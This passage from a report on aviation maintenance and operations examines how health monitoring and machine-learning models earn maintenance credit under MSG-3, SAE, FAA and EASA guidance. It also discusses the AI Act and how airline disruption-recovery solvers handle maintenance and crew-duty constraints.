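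A working group can choose an alternative, which replaces the classic task completely, or a hybrid, which combines monitoring with a reduced version of the task, as with the oil debris sensor and the 500-hour inspection. An alternative has to cover every cause of the failure. At the IMRBPB (2023) meeting, Boeing described a flaw in the logic that could require a group to select a hybrid even when the monitoring covered only the least likely cause and the most serious cause still needed the standard task. Boeing proposed checking effectiveness at the end, once the group knew whether it had an alternative or a hybrid. The board adopted a paper on determining effectiveness that July.

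The main restriction, repeated in IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021), is that the use of monitoring "is limited to non-safety tasks". The amendment also excludes tasks that may turn out to be certification requirements. The third level therefore excludes the two safety categories, 5 and 8. If the backup valve falls into category 8, a working group cannot replace its inspection with data. The tyre check would qualify only if the group decided that low pressure did not belong in a safety category.

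Current guidance is more cautious than the advocates' general argument suggests. The FAA's circular has a "Critical" class and explains how to treat systems in it, but MSG-3 does not let working groups use monitoring for safety tasks, only for tasks where a missed failure would cost money or delay a flight. This use is therefore not a precedent for replacing safety inspections with data.

In the 2021 amendment, the board also restricted IP 180 to features on the aircraft, so the aircraft's certification staff don't have to examine equipment on the ground, which some people had thought it included. Airbus proposed that the manufacturer identify the data and the alert criteria, while the airline's national authority approves the methods used on the ground. Under Boeing's version, the manufacturer is responsible for the data until they leave the aircraft, and the airline is responsible after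 that.

Two years later the industry was still arguing about how good the ground equipment had to be. Delta's representative told the IMRBPB that airlines were already using ground equipment that had not necessarily been approved. American Airlines' representative thought that data collected on the ground probably did not need "the same assurance level", which is hard to reconcile with the FAA's position on equal integrity. A representative of the aircraft maker Archer suggested that the level might depend on how critical the task was, which is closer to the FAA's approach.

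By the IMRBPB (2025) meeting, regulators had approved Boeing maintenance reports that included health monitoring, but Boeing's representative considered it too early to assess how well the monitoring worked. Airbus expected its first applications by the end of 2025 and described the work as a trial. The chairman, from the European regulator EASA, called health monitoring "a new animal" that would need continuous oversight.

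### What the SAE standards add

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published a method for preparing an application. *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP5987A, 2024) covers engines and fills a gap in guidance on ground equipment. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025), also from SAE, extends the method to the whole aircraft and, according to Rajamani, will replace the engine document.

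ARP7122 condenses the work into a checklist of nine questions. In the first, the applicant justifies the monitoring. The next six concern its design, including the success criteria and the measures that limit harm when it fails. The last two cover documentation, upkeep and continued validation in service.

The standard also introduces a broader term, airworthiness credit. Maintenance credit is easy to express when a new task replaces an old one, as in the change from 100 to 500 hours. But if an engine has a debris sensor from the start, there is no old interval from which to calculate a saving. Rajamani explains that MSG-3 accepts monitoring only as a replacement for a classic task, and that the committee wanted a way to include monitoring in a design without a classic task to replace. However, an SAE document cannot change the maintenance method by itself. At the 2022 IMRBPB meeting, EASA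 insisted that any such change had to go through the policy board.

SAE International acknowledges that ARP7122 does not prescribe assurance levels for hardware or software. It also leaves open the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?", which the applicant and the regulator have to settle case by case. This flexibility is useful when the cases range from a tyre to an engine bearing. However, two applicants with similar systems could face different requirements, and an outsider cannot tell from the standard how much evidence supported an approval.

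Meissner and colleagues found the same gap in the guidance they reviewed in 2024, before ARP7122 appeared. That guidance had extensive rules for hardware but none for the minimum performance of a diagnosis or a prediction. They do report one useful benchmark, which is that monitoring that replaces a task should detect faults at least as well as the task did. To use this benchmark, an applicant has to know how well the old inspection detected faults.

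### Which credits regulators have granted

Rajamani counts six applications in ARP7122, five of them with details. SAE describes these as approved, except for one still in progress in 2024. Two come from Delta's maintenance division and use structural monitoring, one on the rear pressure bulkhead of the Boeing 737NG and the other on Wi-Fi antenna installations on the 737-800. In an older precedent, airlines have used engine monitoring on the ground to help qualify twin-engined aircraft for long flights far from an airport.

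These six cases show that regulators sometimes give credit, although Meissner and colleagues quote a 2023 paper stating that regulators, operators and manufacturers "still do not recognize certified credit" for health management. The cases were chosen to illustrate a standard, so they do not show how often applications succeed. Rajamani also does not describe any of them as a learned model.

He doesn't name any application that a regulator refused, so the public record consists mostly of exclusions of whole categories. MSG-3 excludes safety tasks, and the FAA excludes required inspection items.

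Helicopters show how much the first exclusion matters. Vibration monitoring of their gearboxes is well established, and the FAA guidance on using it for credit, MG15, dates from 2003. MG15 already treated monitoring as one chain from aircraft to ground. It calls for approval of the installation, evidence that the algorithms and limits work, and instructions for keeping the equipment accurate. It also suggests measures to compensate for the use of commercial computers on the ground, such as processing the data on two dissimilar machines. Yet in 2023 the helicopter industry's representative told the IMRBPB that no system had yet been certified for credit under IP 170, the board's helicopter proposal. The industry also did not want to adopt IP 180, because most of the components it monitors can fail in ways that fall under categories 5 and 8. The Super Puma accidents, in which gearboxes failed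 on helicopters that carried monitoring, are a reason to keep that exclusion for now.

Rajamani blames certification for much of the slow progress. Regulators are used to approving equipment on board, but health monitoring also includes the data link and the airline's computers. Commercial hardware and software make certification harder. He says this is why so many developers stayed with functions that don't affect safety. He thinks the third level of MSG-3, the FAA circular and the SAE standards have removed one obstacle, and that it will now be harder to argue that regulators oppose monitoring.

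Rajamani helped to develop the SAE standards, so he is partly describing his own work. But Labay's slides support his point about the lack of guidance, since they show that in 2018 the FAA was still asking whether it needed a new regulation or a circular. Cost may have mattered as much. Meissner and colleagues cite a survey of 268 companies, not confined to aviation, in which the lack of a good business case made up 63 per cent of the reasons for not investing in monitoring, and missing data another 23 per cent. If airlines are in the same position, clearer rules will bring fewer applications than Rajamani hopes.

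### Rules written for thresholds

The most serious objection to extending these credits is that the rules suit limits set by engineers and barely address learned models. The FAA defines an alert level as "a predetermined value representing system degradation", established during certification. The 185 psi limit fits that definition. An engineer can explain why it is 185, and can test the software with readings of 184 and 186.

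Now suppose the airline replaces the limit with a model that predicts whether a tyre's pressure will be low within two days, trained on pressures, temperatures and landing weights from past flights. The airline can set a threshold for the model's score, but the same score may mean something different after the supplier retrains the model. A short list of tests can't cover the combinations of values that dozens of inputs may take. The FAA requires a procedure for analysing the impact of changes to the monitored fleet. That could cover retraining, but neither retraining nor machine learning appears in the circular. Rajamani mentions artificial intelligence only briefly, as a complication in testing and verifying commercial equipment.

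Defenders of the present approach can reply that a system's function and the consequences of its failure matter, whatever algorithm it uses. A soft tyre is equally dangerous whether a formula or a learned model missed it. SAE calls its process generic and ties the required integrity to the possible effect on the aircraft. Either kind of system must detect faults at least as well as the old inspection, with the manual task as a fallback and a duty to look for missed faults. An airline could also keep the 185 psi limit running beside the model and send a mechanic if either gave an alert, so that the model could add warnings but not cancel those from the fixed limit.

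This reply is right about how much evidence a regulator should demand, but it does not settle what kind would be convincing. For a conventional program, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A learned model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so someone has to show that the data were suitable, which is the purpose of learning assurance. Meissner and colleagues found existing guidance vaguest for the later stages of the chain, which include diagnosis, prediction and advice to the mechanic. Learned models are used mostly in those stages, usually on the ground. Under the division that Airbus and Boeing proposed, the authority that oversees the airline would judge such a model, and the specialists who certified the aircraft would not have to examine it.

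## The case for assuring learned models before anyone relies on them

EASA wants evidence, before anyone relies on a learned model, that the model's data and training suited its purpose. Tracing requirements to code cannot supply that evidence, because a learned model is a large set of numbers, and no particular number fulfils a requirement such as "detect a valve that opens slowly". A training program adjusted the numbers until the model's outputs fitted past data.

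In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why ordinary software tests are not enough to assure learned models. Developers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may do something unintended. But every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

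A trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, but it relies on correlations that may hold only in its training records. Suppose an airline's oldest aircraft all fly from a coastal base. A model trained on the fleet's records to predict corrosion could attribute to age the damage that salt air caused. It would do well in tests on the same fleet but underestimate corrosion on a new aircraft moved to the coast, and a review of the code would not reveal the problem.

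### The corrosion model in EASA's concept paper

EASA sets out its approach in a concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of which was published in March 2024. The paper is guidance for companies preparing an application, and EASA does not present it as definitive. Its four parts are an analysis of what the system is for and what could go wrong, assurance of the model, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

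One of EASA's two maintenance examples is a corrosion model. Airlines now control corrosion by inspecting each area of the structure at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust based on what mechanics find. The model would estimate the corrosion risk at individual places in each aircraft, using where the aircraft has been and how much rain, pollution and de-icing fluid it has been exposed to there. It would also use repairs, inspection findings from the whole fleet and the type of cargo, since some cargo, such as seafood, may contribute to corrosion.

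The estimate goes to the continuing airworthiness management organisation, which decides what maintenance an aircraft needs and when. Its planners could inspect a badly exposed area early and a lightly exposed one late. EASA expects this to improve safety and cut costs, partly because mechanics would do less damage getting to sound structure. Inspecting late is effectively maintenance credit, so this model would go beyond the advisory role of easyJet's programme.

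EASA then classifies the system by how much people delegate to it. The examples in the last column follow EASA's discussion, except those for Levels 2A and 2B, which are invented.

| Level | What the system does | The corrosion model at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Sends planners a weekly report on each aircraft |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Warns them when an area reaches an alert threshold |
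| 2A | Carries out actions that a person directs | Books the hangar slot for an inspection a planner has chosen |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Books inspections itself, and a planner can cancel them |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Schedules inspections without a planner |

EASA classes levels 1A and 1B as assistance and levels 2A and 2B as human-AI teaming. It places the corrosion model at 1A because the model provides information without suggesting an action, but concedes that a first version might count as 1B. It adds that people can always inspect an area the system has not selected, or reject an inspection it requests.

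A planner can override both unnecessary requests and missed defects, but is more likely to notice an unnecessary request. If the model wrongly rates a corroded area as sound, the planner sees one low number among many and has no reason to check it. Level 1A describes how people and software divide the work, so a system at that level can still lead to a dangerous omission. EASA assesses the severity of an error separately, in the safety assessment.

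The corrosion example covers only two of EASA's numbered objectives. Under CO-03, the applicant determines what the system consists of, and under CL-01, the applicant classifies it and justifies the classification. The example includes no analysis of what happens when the model is wrong and no requirements for the data. EASA acknowledges that it has only partially applied the guidance to its examples.

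In the second maintenance example, a portable infrared camera highlights possible damage in composite structure, and an inspector decides whether to release the aircraft, look more closely or order a repair. EASA places this at Level 1B and applies objective CO-04, under which the applicant documents how people will use the system, who does what, and within which limits. The limits here include the type of structure, the material and the kind of damage, just as human inspectors qualify only for certain methods on certain structures. EASA expects more consistent inspections, especially at night, when inspectors' attention varies. It also warns that inspectors who trust the system may check less thoroughly where it shows no defect.

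In this example, EASA treats the model like test equipment, which mechanics already calibrate on sample pieces with known defects. The user trains the model on a standard set of samples defined by the manufacturer, then demonstrates that it classifies all of them correctly. A model can pass this test by memorising the samples. The test therefore fits badly with the rest of EASA's approach, which asks developers to test on independent data to avoid this problem.

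### From inspection records to a finished model

Learning assurance extends development assurance to cover errors in the learning process. It should also show that the model generalises, that is, performs well on cases it was not trained on. EASA's steps apply to the corrosion model as well as to anything on the flight deck, although EASA does not work through the corrosion case.

The developer begins with the operational design domain. For the corrosion model this might cover one aircraft type, up to 20 years old, flying in certain climates with certain cargoes. EASA wants the developer to define these parameters for the model and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. If an airline opened a base in a climate outside the domain, it would have no assurance for the predictions there, and its planners would need to return to fixed intervals.

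The data set must also be complete, which EASA defines as sufficiently covering the whole operational design domain. This is hard to achieve. Suppose the developer distinguishes four climates, four age bands, three levels of exposure to de-icing fluid, three kinds of cargo and 20 areas of the structure. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 20, or 2,880 combinations. With 10,000 inspection records, the average is about 3.5 per combination, but airlines keep similar aircraft on similar routes, so many combinations will have no records. The developer can collect more data, narrow the domain, or justify treating neighbouring combinations as alike.

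The records must also be accurate. If one mechanic writes "light corrosion" where another would write "moderate", the model learns differences between mechanics as well as between aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues list correct labelling, accuracy and completeness among the data qualities that EASA wants developers to specify and then verify, under objectives DM-07 and DM-08. Developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set kept for the end.

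Developers train the model offline, before it enters service. EASA's guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers, such as an aircraft's history paired with the corrosion that mechanics found. The developer records the data, software and settings behind each version so that an engineer can work out where a bad prediction came from. If the developer relies on the training software as part of the evidence, that software must be qualified too.

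To verify a model, the developer chooses performance measures and applies them to independent data. For corrosion, the share of badly corroded areas that the model rates as sound would be a more useful measure than average accuracy. The developer also tests robustness, for example by checking that a small error in the rainfall figure does not change a high predicted risk to a low one.

Objective LM-04 goes further and calls for a quantified bound on generalisation, a limit on how much worse the model may perform in service than in its tests. Such bounds are hard to establish, particularly when the failures that matter are rare. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for establishing them and for measuring robustness and the completeness of data. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software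 company Numalis carried out the project, and EASA has published their final report. The need for this research suggests that the methods were still unsettled when EASA wrote its objectives.

Finally, the developer moves the trained model to the computer that will run it and shows that the move has not degraded it. This matters most for aircraft equipment, which has far less computing power than the machines used for training. But EASA also wants an impact analysis whenever the platform changes, so an airline that moved its models to another cloud provider would probably need one. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, and calls the result a W.

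### Explaining the output and watching it in service

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Developers and auditors need enough insight into the model to find the causes of errors, while users need an explanation they can act on at the time. For the corrosion model, a user might be told that the rear cargo floor scores high because the aircraft has carried seafood on 40 flights. The planner could then check whether the cargo records are right. If a model remains partly opaque, EASA expects extra measures to contain the risk. A simple measure would be to set a maximum interval that the model cannot extend.

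The system should also record data for monitoring safe use, updating the safety assessment and investigating accidents. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance and changes in the data after the model enters service.

The corrosion model would be hard to monitor because its errors are found only by inspection. If planners send mechanics mainly to high-scoring areas, they will find false alarms but learn very little about corrosion in low-scoring areas. An airline could estimate how much corrosion the model misses by continuing to inspect a random sample of low-scoring areas on the old schedule, though this would give up part of the saving.

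### From guidance to European rules

The concept paper does not bind airlines. EASA opened a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, to turn it into regulation. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA first writes a general framework for trustworthy AI, then generic guidance on complying with it, and in the last two parts adapts the rules of individual aviation domains.

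EASA published the general framework on 10 November 2025 as a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, it includes both supervised and unsupervised learning. Including unsupervised learning is useful for maintenance, where developers often have plenty of data from healthy parts but few labelled failures. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the present level of safety and benefit innovation and efficiency.

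The public could comment on the proposal until March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to those comments. It is too early to tell which objections EASA will accept or how much of the text will change.

The second proposal matters more to airlines because it will connect the framework to the rules they already follow. When EASA launched the first proposal, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second would follow in 2026. It had not appeared by EASA's AI conference in Cologne in the second week of September, when AVweb still described it as a future step.

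On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its present roadmap. Issue 02 remains the basis for the rulemaking task.

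### Does the AI Act apply to a maintenance server?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets out requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. These requirements will apply to airlines mainly through aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. Broadly, a safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails.

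A predictive maintenance model on an airline's server does not clearly fit this description, because the server is not part of the aircraft and a missed alert adds no danger as long as every scheduled inspection continues. The description fits better once the airline lengthens an inspection interval because of the model. The European Commission has drafted guidance with examples to help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026) reported that comments were open until 23 June.

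EASA's plans do not depend on the answer. Its terms of reference cover the domains named in Article 108 and "other affected aviation domains". It intends to amend regulations including those on continuing airworthiness and air operations, and the organisations affected include airlines and continuing airworthiness management organisations. The task therefore covers ground-based maintenance tools, and EASA could use the air operations rules to regulate tools in the operations control centre. An airline's obligations for either kind of tool would depend on the second proposal.

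A further difficulty is that an operations control centre could use a recovery program that EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, only partly covers. The proposal covers data-driven systems, so it would apply to a learned part, such as a forecast of how long a runway will stay closed, but seemingly not to a solver that searches for a plan using hand-written rules and costs. The proposed Issue 03, which has chapters on symbolic AI, might eventually bring some conventional solvers under EASA's guidance as well.

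### The American route and the joint standard

The FAA agrees with EASA about the problem but prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety keeps existing certification methods wherever they work and introduces AI in low-risk uses first. It distinguishes "learned" models, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" models, which keep changing in service, and starts with learned models. When a project needs something new, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in an issue paper, which records how that system will comply.

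Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. The company described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on that basis. The pilots can ignore the recommendation, so the function was at level D, the second-lowest assurance level.

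This is a real precedent, but it was easy to test because Collins could presumably use the conventional algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test cases as it wanted. No algorithm calculates how much corrosion is under a cargo floor, so the developer of a maintenance model has to wait for someone to open the floor and look.

The two regulators also differ in emphasis, although both ask for evidence of performance. The FAA is concerned that the industry's draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the model they deploy. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input and coverage of the valid inputs, and to prove that the finished model meets them. For maintenance, there is good reason to want evidence about both the process and the finished model. A review of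 the process could uncover mislabelled inspections that corrupt both the training and test sets, but only a test of the finished model can show how many corroded areas it misses.

Both regulators take part in the joint committee writing that standard. SAE's G-34 and WG-114, a working group of the European standards body EUROCAE, have worked on it together since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C, which corresponds to "major" failures, so developers cannot use it when an error could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA sets the same limits for its first approvals.

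Committee members were then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The target for publication was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the third quarter, and its *WG-114* page gives a December target. The delay affects the European rules because NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft. EASA had already worried that the standard would arrive too late to support them.

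Even a finished standard would leave a gap for airlines. The draft covers equipment on aircraft and in air traffic management, but not an airline's maintenance server or human factors. In the United States, an airline seeking credit for a learned model on the ground would still begin with the FAA's health-monitoring circular, AC 43-218, which does not mention machine learning. The developer could use the committee's methods for data and testing, but would have to persuade the regulator that they were appropriate.

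### What it costs to wait for the evidence

Assurance on this scale is expensive, and its cost could keep useful models out of service. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA do not agree on a common process, duplicated certification could make machine learning uneconomic, putting at risk benefits such as earlier detection of mechanical failures. Their companies would pay for the duplication, but the concern is also about safety. If an airline abandons a model because it cannot afford the evidence, a failure the model would have caught may go unnoticed.

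easyJet's 82 models, counting those still in calibration, give an idea of the burden. If each needed half a year of one engineer's time for assurance, which is only a guess, the total would be 41 years of work. Each model has its own component, sensors and failure modes, so much of the evidence for one would not carry over to the next. And the airline would have to repeat some of it whenever a supplier modified a part.

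EASA says that assurance effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance. Its conference paper proposes that a tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification, to a level that suits the risk, if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity. The tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies that output. The draft industry standard likewise varies its objectives with the effect on safety.

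The test gives sensible results for the anti-ice valve. When an alert only prompts an extra inspection, a mechanic checks the valve and the scheduled inspections continue, so the airline could argue that the model needs no qualification. When an engineer closes a pilot's report because the anomaly score is low, nobody has checked the valve and the airline is relying on the model. The airline is also relying on a model when planners use one to postpone a corrosion inspection. Most of easyJet's 82 models would probably count as advisory tools, and the 41 years would shrink to cover only the few models for which the airline wanted credit.

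How the test applies depends largely on the words "fully and independently", however. Mechanics who respond to alerts verify only the parts that the model has flagged. Scheduled inspections verify the others, but they stop being independent if mechanics look less carefully at a part because they know it has a low score. EASA has yet to turn the test into detailed requirements for airlines. In its plan for 2024 to 2027, summarised in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, work on trustworthy AI tools is separate from RMT.0742.

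Proportionate rules also do little to help a model when a missed fault would matter but the credit would save only modest sums. AIN quotes EASA's wish to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which offers a cheaper option for such a model. An airline could run the corrosion model for several years without showing planners its predictions, keep every inspection on the old schedule, and compare the predictions with what the inspections found. Because mechanics would still open up the areas that the model rated as sound, the airline would learn how often those ratings were wrong. It would pay for both the model and the inspections in the meantime.

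## Views on how far to automate disruption recovery

Most of a recovery solver is ordinary optimisation software, so learning assurance would cover only the parts that learn from data. How much of the decision an airline should hand to the solver is still an open question. The answer depends on what the solver can check, which depends on how it builds a plan.

### How a recovery solver builds a plan

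The solver generates candidate routes and pairings from the disrupted schedule and the positions of aircraft and crews. A route is a sequence of flights, with times, that one aircraft could fly. A pairing is a sequence of flights that one crew could work, normally starting and ending at its base. Each candidate has a cost, which may include delay, fuel, hotels and compensation.

The solver then picks the cheapest combination in which exactly one route and one pairing cover each flight, unless it cancels the flight. Mathematicians call this set partitioning, because the chosen candidates divide up the flights with no gaps or overlaps. In symbols, the solver has to

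minimise Σᵣ cᵣxᵣ + Σₚ dₚzₚ + Σᵢ kᵢyᵢ

so that, for every flight i,

Σᵣ aᵢᵣxᵣ + yᵢ = 1 and Σₚ bᵢₚzₚ + yᵢ = 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵣ | 1 if the solver chooses aircraft route r, otherwise 0 |
| zₚ | 1 if it chooses crew pairing p, otherwise 0 |
| yᵢ | 1 if it cancels flight i, otherwise 0 |
| cᵣ, dₚ, kᵢ | The cost of route r, of pairing p and of cancelling flight i |
| aᵢᵣ | 1 if route r includes flight i, otherwise 0 |
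| bᵢₚ | 1 if pairing p includes flight i, otherwise 0 |

The first equation requires each flight to have one aircraft or be cancelled, and the second does the same for crews. Others limit each aircraft to one route and each crew to one pairing, and restrict crews to the aircraft types they are licensed to fly.

The program applies most hard constraints earlier, when it generates the candidates. It leaves out any pairing that exceeds a duty limit, any route that keeps an aircraft away from maintenance past the deadline, and any route to an airport that the aircraft lacks the equipment or authorisation to use. A plan built from legal candidates is legal, provided the program had the right rules and facts.

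An airline with 500 flights a day has far too many candidates to list. According to *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for search programs written by language models, crew planners typically use column generation. The solver finds the best plan it can make from a small set of candidates and uses that plan to estimate what covering each flight is worth. It then looks for a new candidate that costs less than the total worth of covering its flights, adds it, and solves again, until it can find no more. Commercial solvers can plan a month of crew work this way for tens of thousands of flights, but in a disruption the airline needs an answer in minutes.

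### A swap that looks cheapest

Suppose it is the afternoon of 5 February, and the airliner with the locked anti-ice valve, aircraft A, is still flying. Its ten-day deferral ends at midnight. The plan is for A to fly to Milan and back, landing at the hub at 21:00, and for a mechanic to replace the valve between 21:30 and 23:30. Nobody expects icing on any of the routes. Aircraft B should fly to Faro and stay there overnight, but it is running two hours late. A reserve aircraft, C, is parked at the hub. Crews are available for every option, so the solver has to choose only among these aircraft routes:

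| Candidate route | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| A to Milan and back, on time | €0 |
| B to Milan and back, 20 minutes late | €3,000 |
| A to Faro overnight, on time | €1,000 |
| B to Faro overnight, two hours late | €18,000 |
| C to Faro overnight, on time | €9,000 |

Cancelling either trip would cost at least €30,000. The cheapest plan, at €4,000, is to send A to Faro and B to Milan. But Faro has no spare valve and no mechanic qualified to fit one, so the deferral would expire while A was there.

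If the solver's data include the repair, A has to be at the hub at 21:30. The solver drops the route that takes A to Faro, and the cheapest remaining plan sends C to Faro and A to Milan for €9,000. Obeying the rule costs the airline an extra €5,000.

If an engineer has recorded the deferral in the technical log but the record has not reached the solver, all five routes stay on the list and the solver presents the €4,000 swap as feasible. A more powerful optimiser would select the same swap, perhaps sooner. Besides the deadline, the solver needs data on which airports have the part and a mechanic. Without that data, it cannot distinguish Faro from the hub.

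Some designers penalise a missed repair instead of forbidding it. With a penalty of €50,000, the swap would cost €54,000, and the solver would reject it. But if the only alternative were to cancel flights at a cost of €70,000, the solver would choose the swap. A hard constraint therefore has to rule out the swap whatever the alternative costs.

### How two recent solvers treat the rules

*Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver from KLM and Utrecht University that uses both approaches. The solver improves a disrupted schedule step by step instead of choosing from a list of candidates. It picks a problem at random, such as two flights that overlap on one aircraft, and tries a swap, a delay or a cancellation. It keeps any change that lowers the cost and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes accepts one that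 raises it, though less often as the search goes on. This technique is called simulated annealing.

Each maintenance task in this solver has a fixed aircraft, airport, start time and end time, and the solver may not move or cancel it. This constraint would rule out the Faro swap only if somebody had entered the valve repair as a task.

Plans may breach duty and rest limits during the search, but each breach adds a penalty proportional to its length. The penalty rises as the search continues, to keep breaches out of the final plan as far as possible. The full solver resolved every test disruption, so the method seems to have worked in those tests. However, a rising penalty does not guarantee that the final plan is free of breaches, so an airline would still need a final check that rejects any plan containing one.

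The team tested the solver on KLM's European network of about 500 flights a day. They simulated 100 disruptions with widespread delays and 100 in which an aircraft, a crew or both became unavailable. In the delay simulations, the solver took 16 seconds on average and cut the cost of delays, cancellations and missed connections by 42 per cent, compared with a simple program that passes each delay on to the next flight. Total cost, which includes operating the flights, fell by only 1.25 per cent.

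A third method first found the best plan for the aircraft alone, then used the simple program to plan the crews. It took over 19 minutes and raised disruption costs by 47 per cent, because crews could not follow the aircraft plan without many more delays. This is good evidence for planning aircraft and crews together. The researchers did not compare the solver with human controllers or measure safety.

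In *Disruption Management in Airline Operations*, Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues (2025) describe AIRS, a solver from the software company Quantumz.io that takes a different approach to maintenance. They would prefer to forbid missed maintenance, but in a severe disruption a strict rule can leave the solver with no feasible plan. AIRS may therefore miss a task at a high penalty, but it then assigns the aircraft no more flights, so the aircraft does not fly without its maintenance. A developer who copied the penalty but left out the grounding would recreate the problem with the Faro swap.

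### Where machine learning comes in

Simulated annealing does not learn from past disruptions, and the core of AIRS is conventional optimisation. Airlines and researchers have mostly added learning around the solver, and the risk depends on where they put it.

The solver relies on delay forecasts. Finnair uses weather data to predict major delays up to 12 hours ahead and has connected the tool to its operations control centre, according to Cognizant's *How agentic AI can improve the guest experience by easing travel disruption* (2026). A wrong forecast can make an illegal plan look legal. If the model predicts that a runway will reopen at 14:00 and it reopens at 16:00, a crew with an hour to spare will exceed its duty limit, and the airline will have to find another crew or cancel the flight.

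Machine learning can also narrow the search. De Bruin and colleagues review a 2023 method by Eikelenboom and Santos that ranks which parts of the network are worth considering. The method resolved disruptions on networks of about 327 flights in 70 seconds, though with what seemed relatively many cancellations. *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025) cites other work that trained models to choose which columns a solver should consider. If such a model overlooks a good swap, the airline pays more, but the solver's plan must still follow the rules.

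Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 2023 to train a policy, or a way of choosing actions, for choosing which kind of change a search should try next. De Bruin and colleagues report that the largest test had 931 flights and took 15 seconds, but the data were synthetic. When a policy only suggests the next change, the program running the search can enforce the rules. An airline would need a separate program to check the plans if a policy assigned aircraft directly.

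The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to work out the landing order of arriving aircraft. In experiments, it reduced both total delay and the rate of conflicts between aircraft. However, a solver with separation as a hard constraint would not return any plan that contained a conflict.

A language model is easier to justify as an interface. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) describes language models for public transport that turn a question into code or a database query, and warns that a recommendation that looks useful must still satisfy the network's constraints. An airline controller could type "keep aircraft A at the hub tonight" and have the model write the constraint. The model might pick the wrong aircraft, or encode the order as a preference rather than a requirement, so the controller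 should see the constraint in plain words before the solver runs.

### A commercial aid with people behind it

GE Aerospace's marketing presents recovery software as a commercial tool. *Network Operations Optimization* (2024) describes software that shows users the key factors behind each solution and lets them decide which solutions to commit or exclude. In *Network Operations Platform*, the company claims its wider suite can cut disruption costs by up to 15 per cent.

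The safety argument for treating the solver this way is that it cannot release a flight. Crew control still checks the crew's qualifications and hours, and the dispatcher and captain still decide whether to go. Coded rules remove most illegal options before anyone sees them. In the Faro example, an engineer in maintenance control should notice that aircraft A is leaving the hub with only hours left on its deferral. Even if nobody notices until morning, the likely result is a stranded aircraft and the cost of flying out a mechanic and a valve. On this view, certifying the optimiser would delay better products without making flights safer.

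This is persuasive on an ordinary day, as long as the checks are independent. If the solver, maintenance control and the dispatcher all rely on the same feed, and the deferral is missing from it, all three will miss it. They may also be using different versions of the plan. Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* gives the example of a late aircraft whose replacement needs a new crew check and a new dispatch check. If conditions change during those checks, the staff have to check again.

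Legal recovery plans can also tire crews. GE Aerospace's *Network Operations* (2024) includes "moving and extending crews" among its recovery actions. A solver that minimises cost will use duty hours up to the limit whenever that saves money. Even if every pairing is legal, many more crews than usual could finish close to their limits on a badly disrupted day.

### A system that shapes safety decisions

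The alternative is to treat the solver's rules and data as safety measures and ask for evidence that they work. Among regulators, EASA comes close to this view. Its proposed test for qualifying tools seems to cover a solver if nobody fully and independently verifies the solver's plans.

There is a strong case for assuring a solver even when people make the final choice, because it still influences that choice. Controllers who receive five ranked plans will probably choose one of them, and may never see a sixth that costs slightly more but gives crews a longer rest. Under pressure, they may also accept the first plan without much thought.

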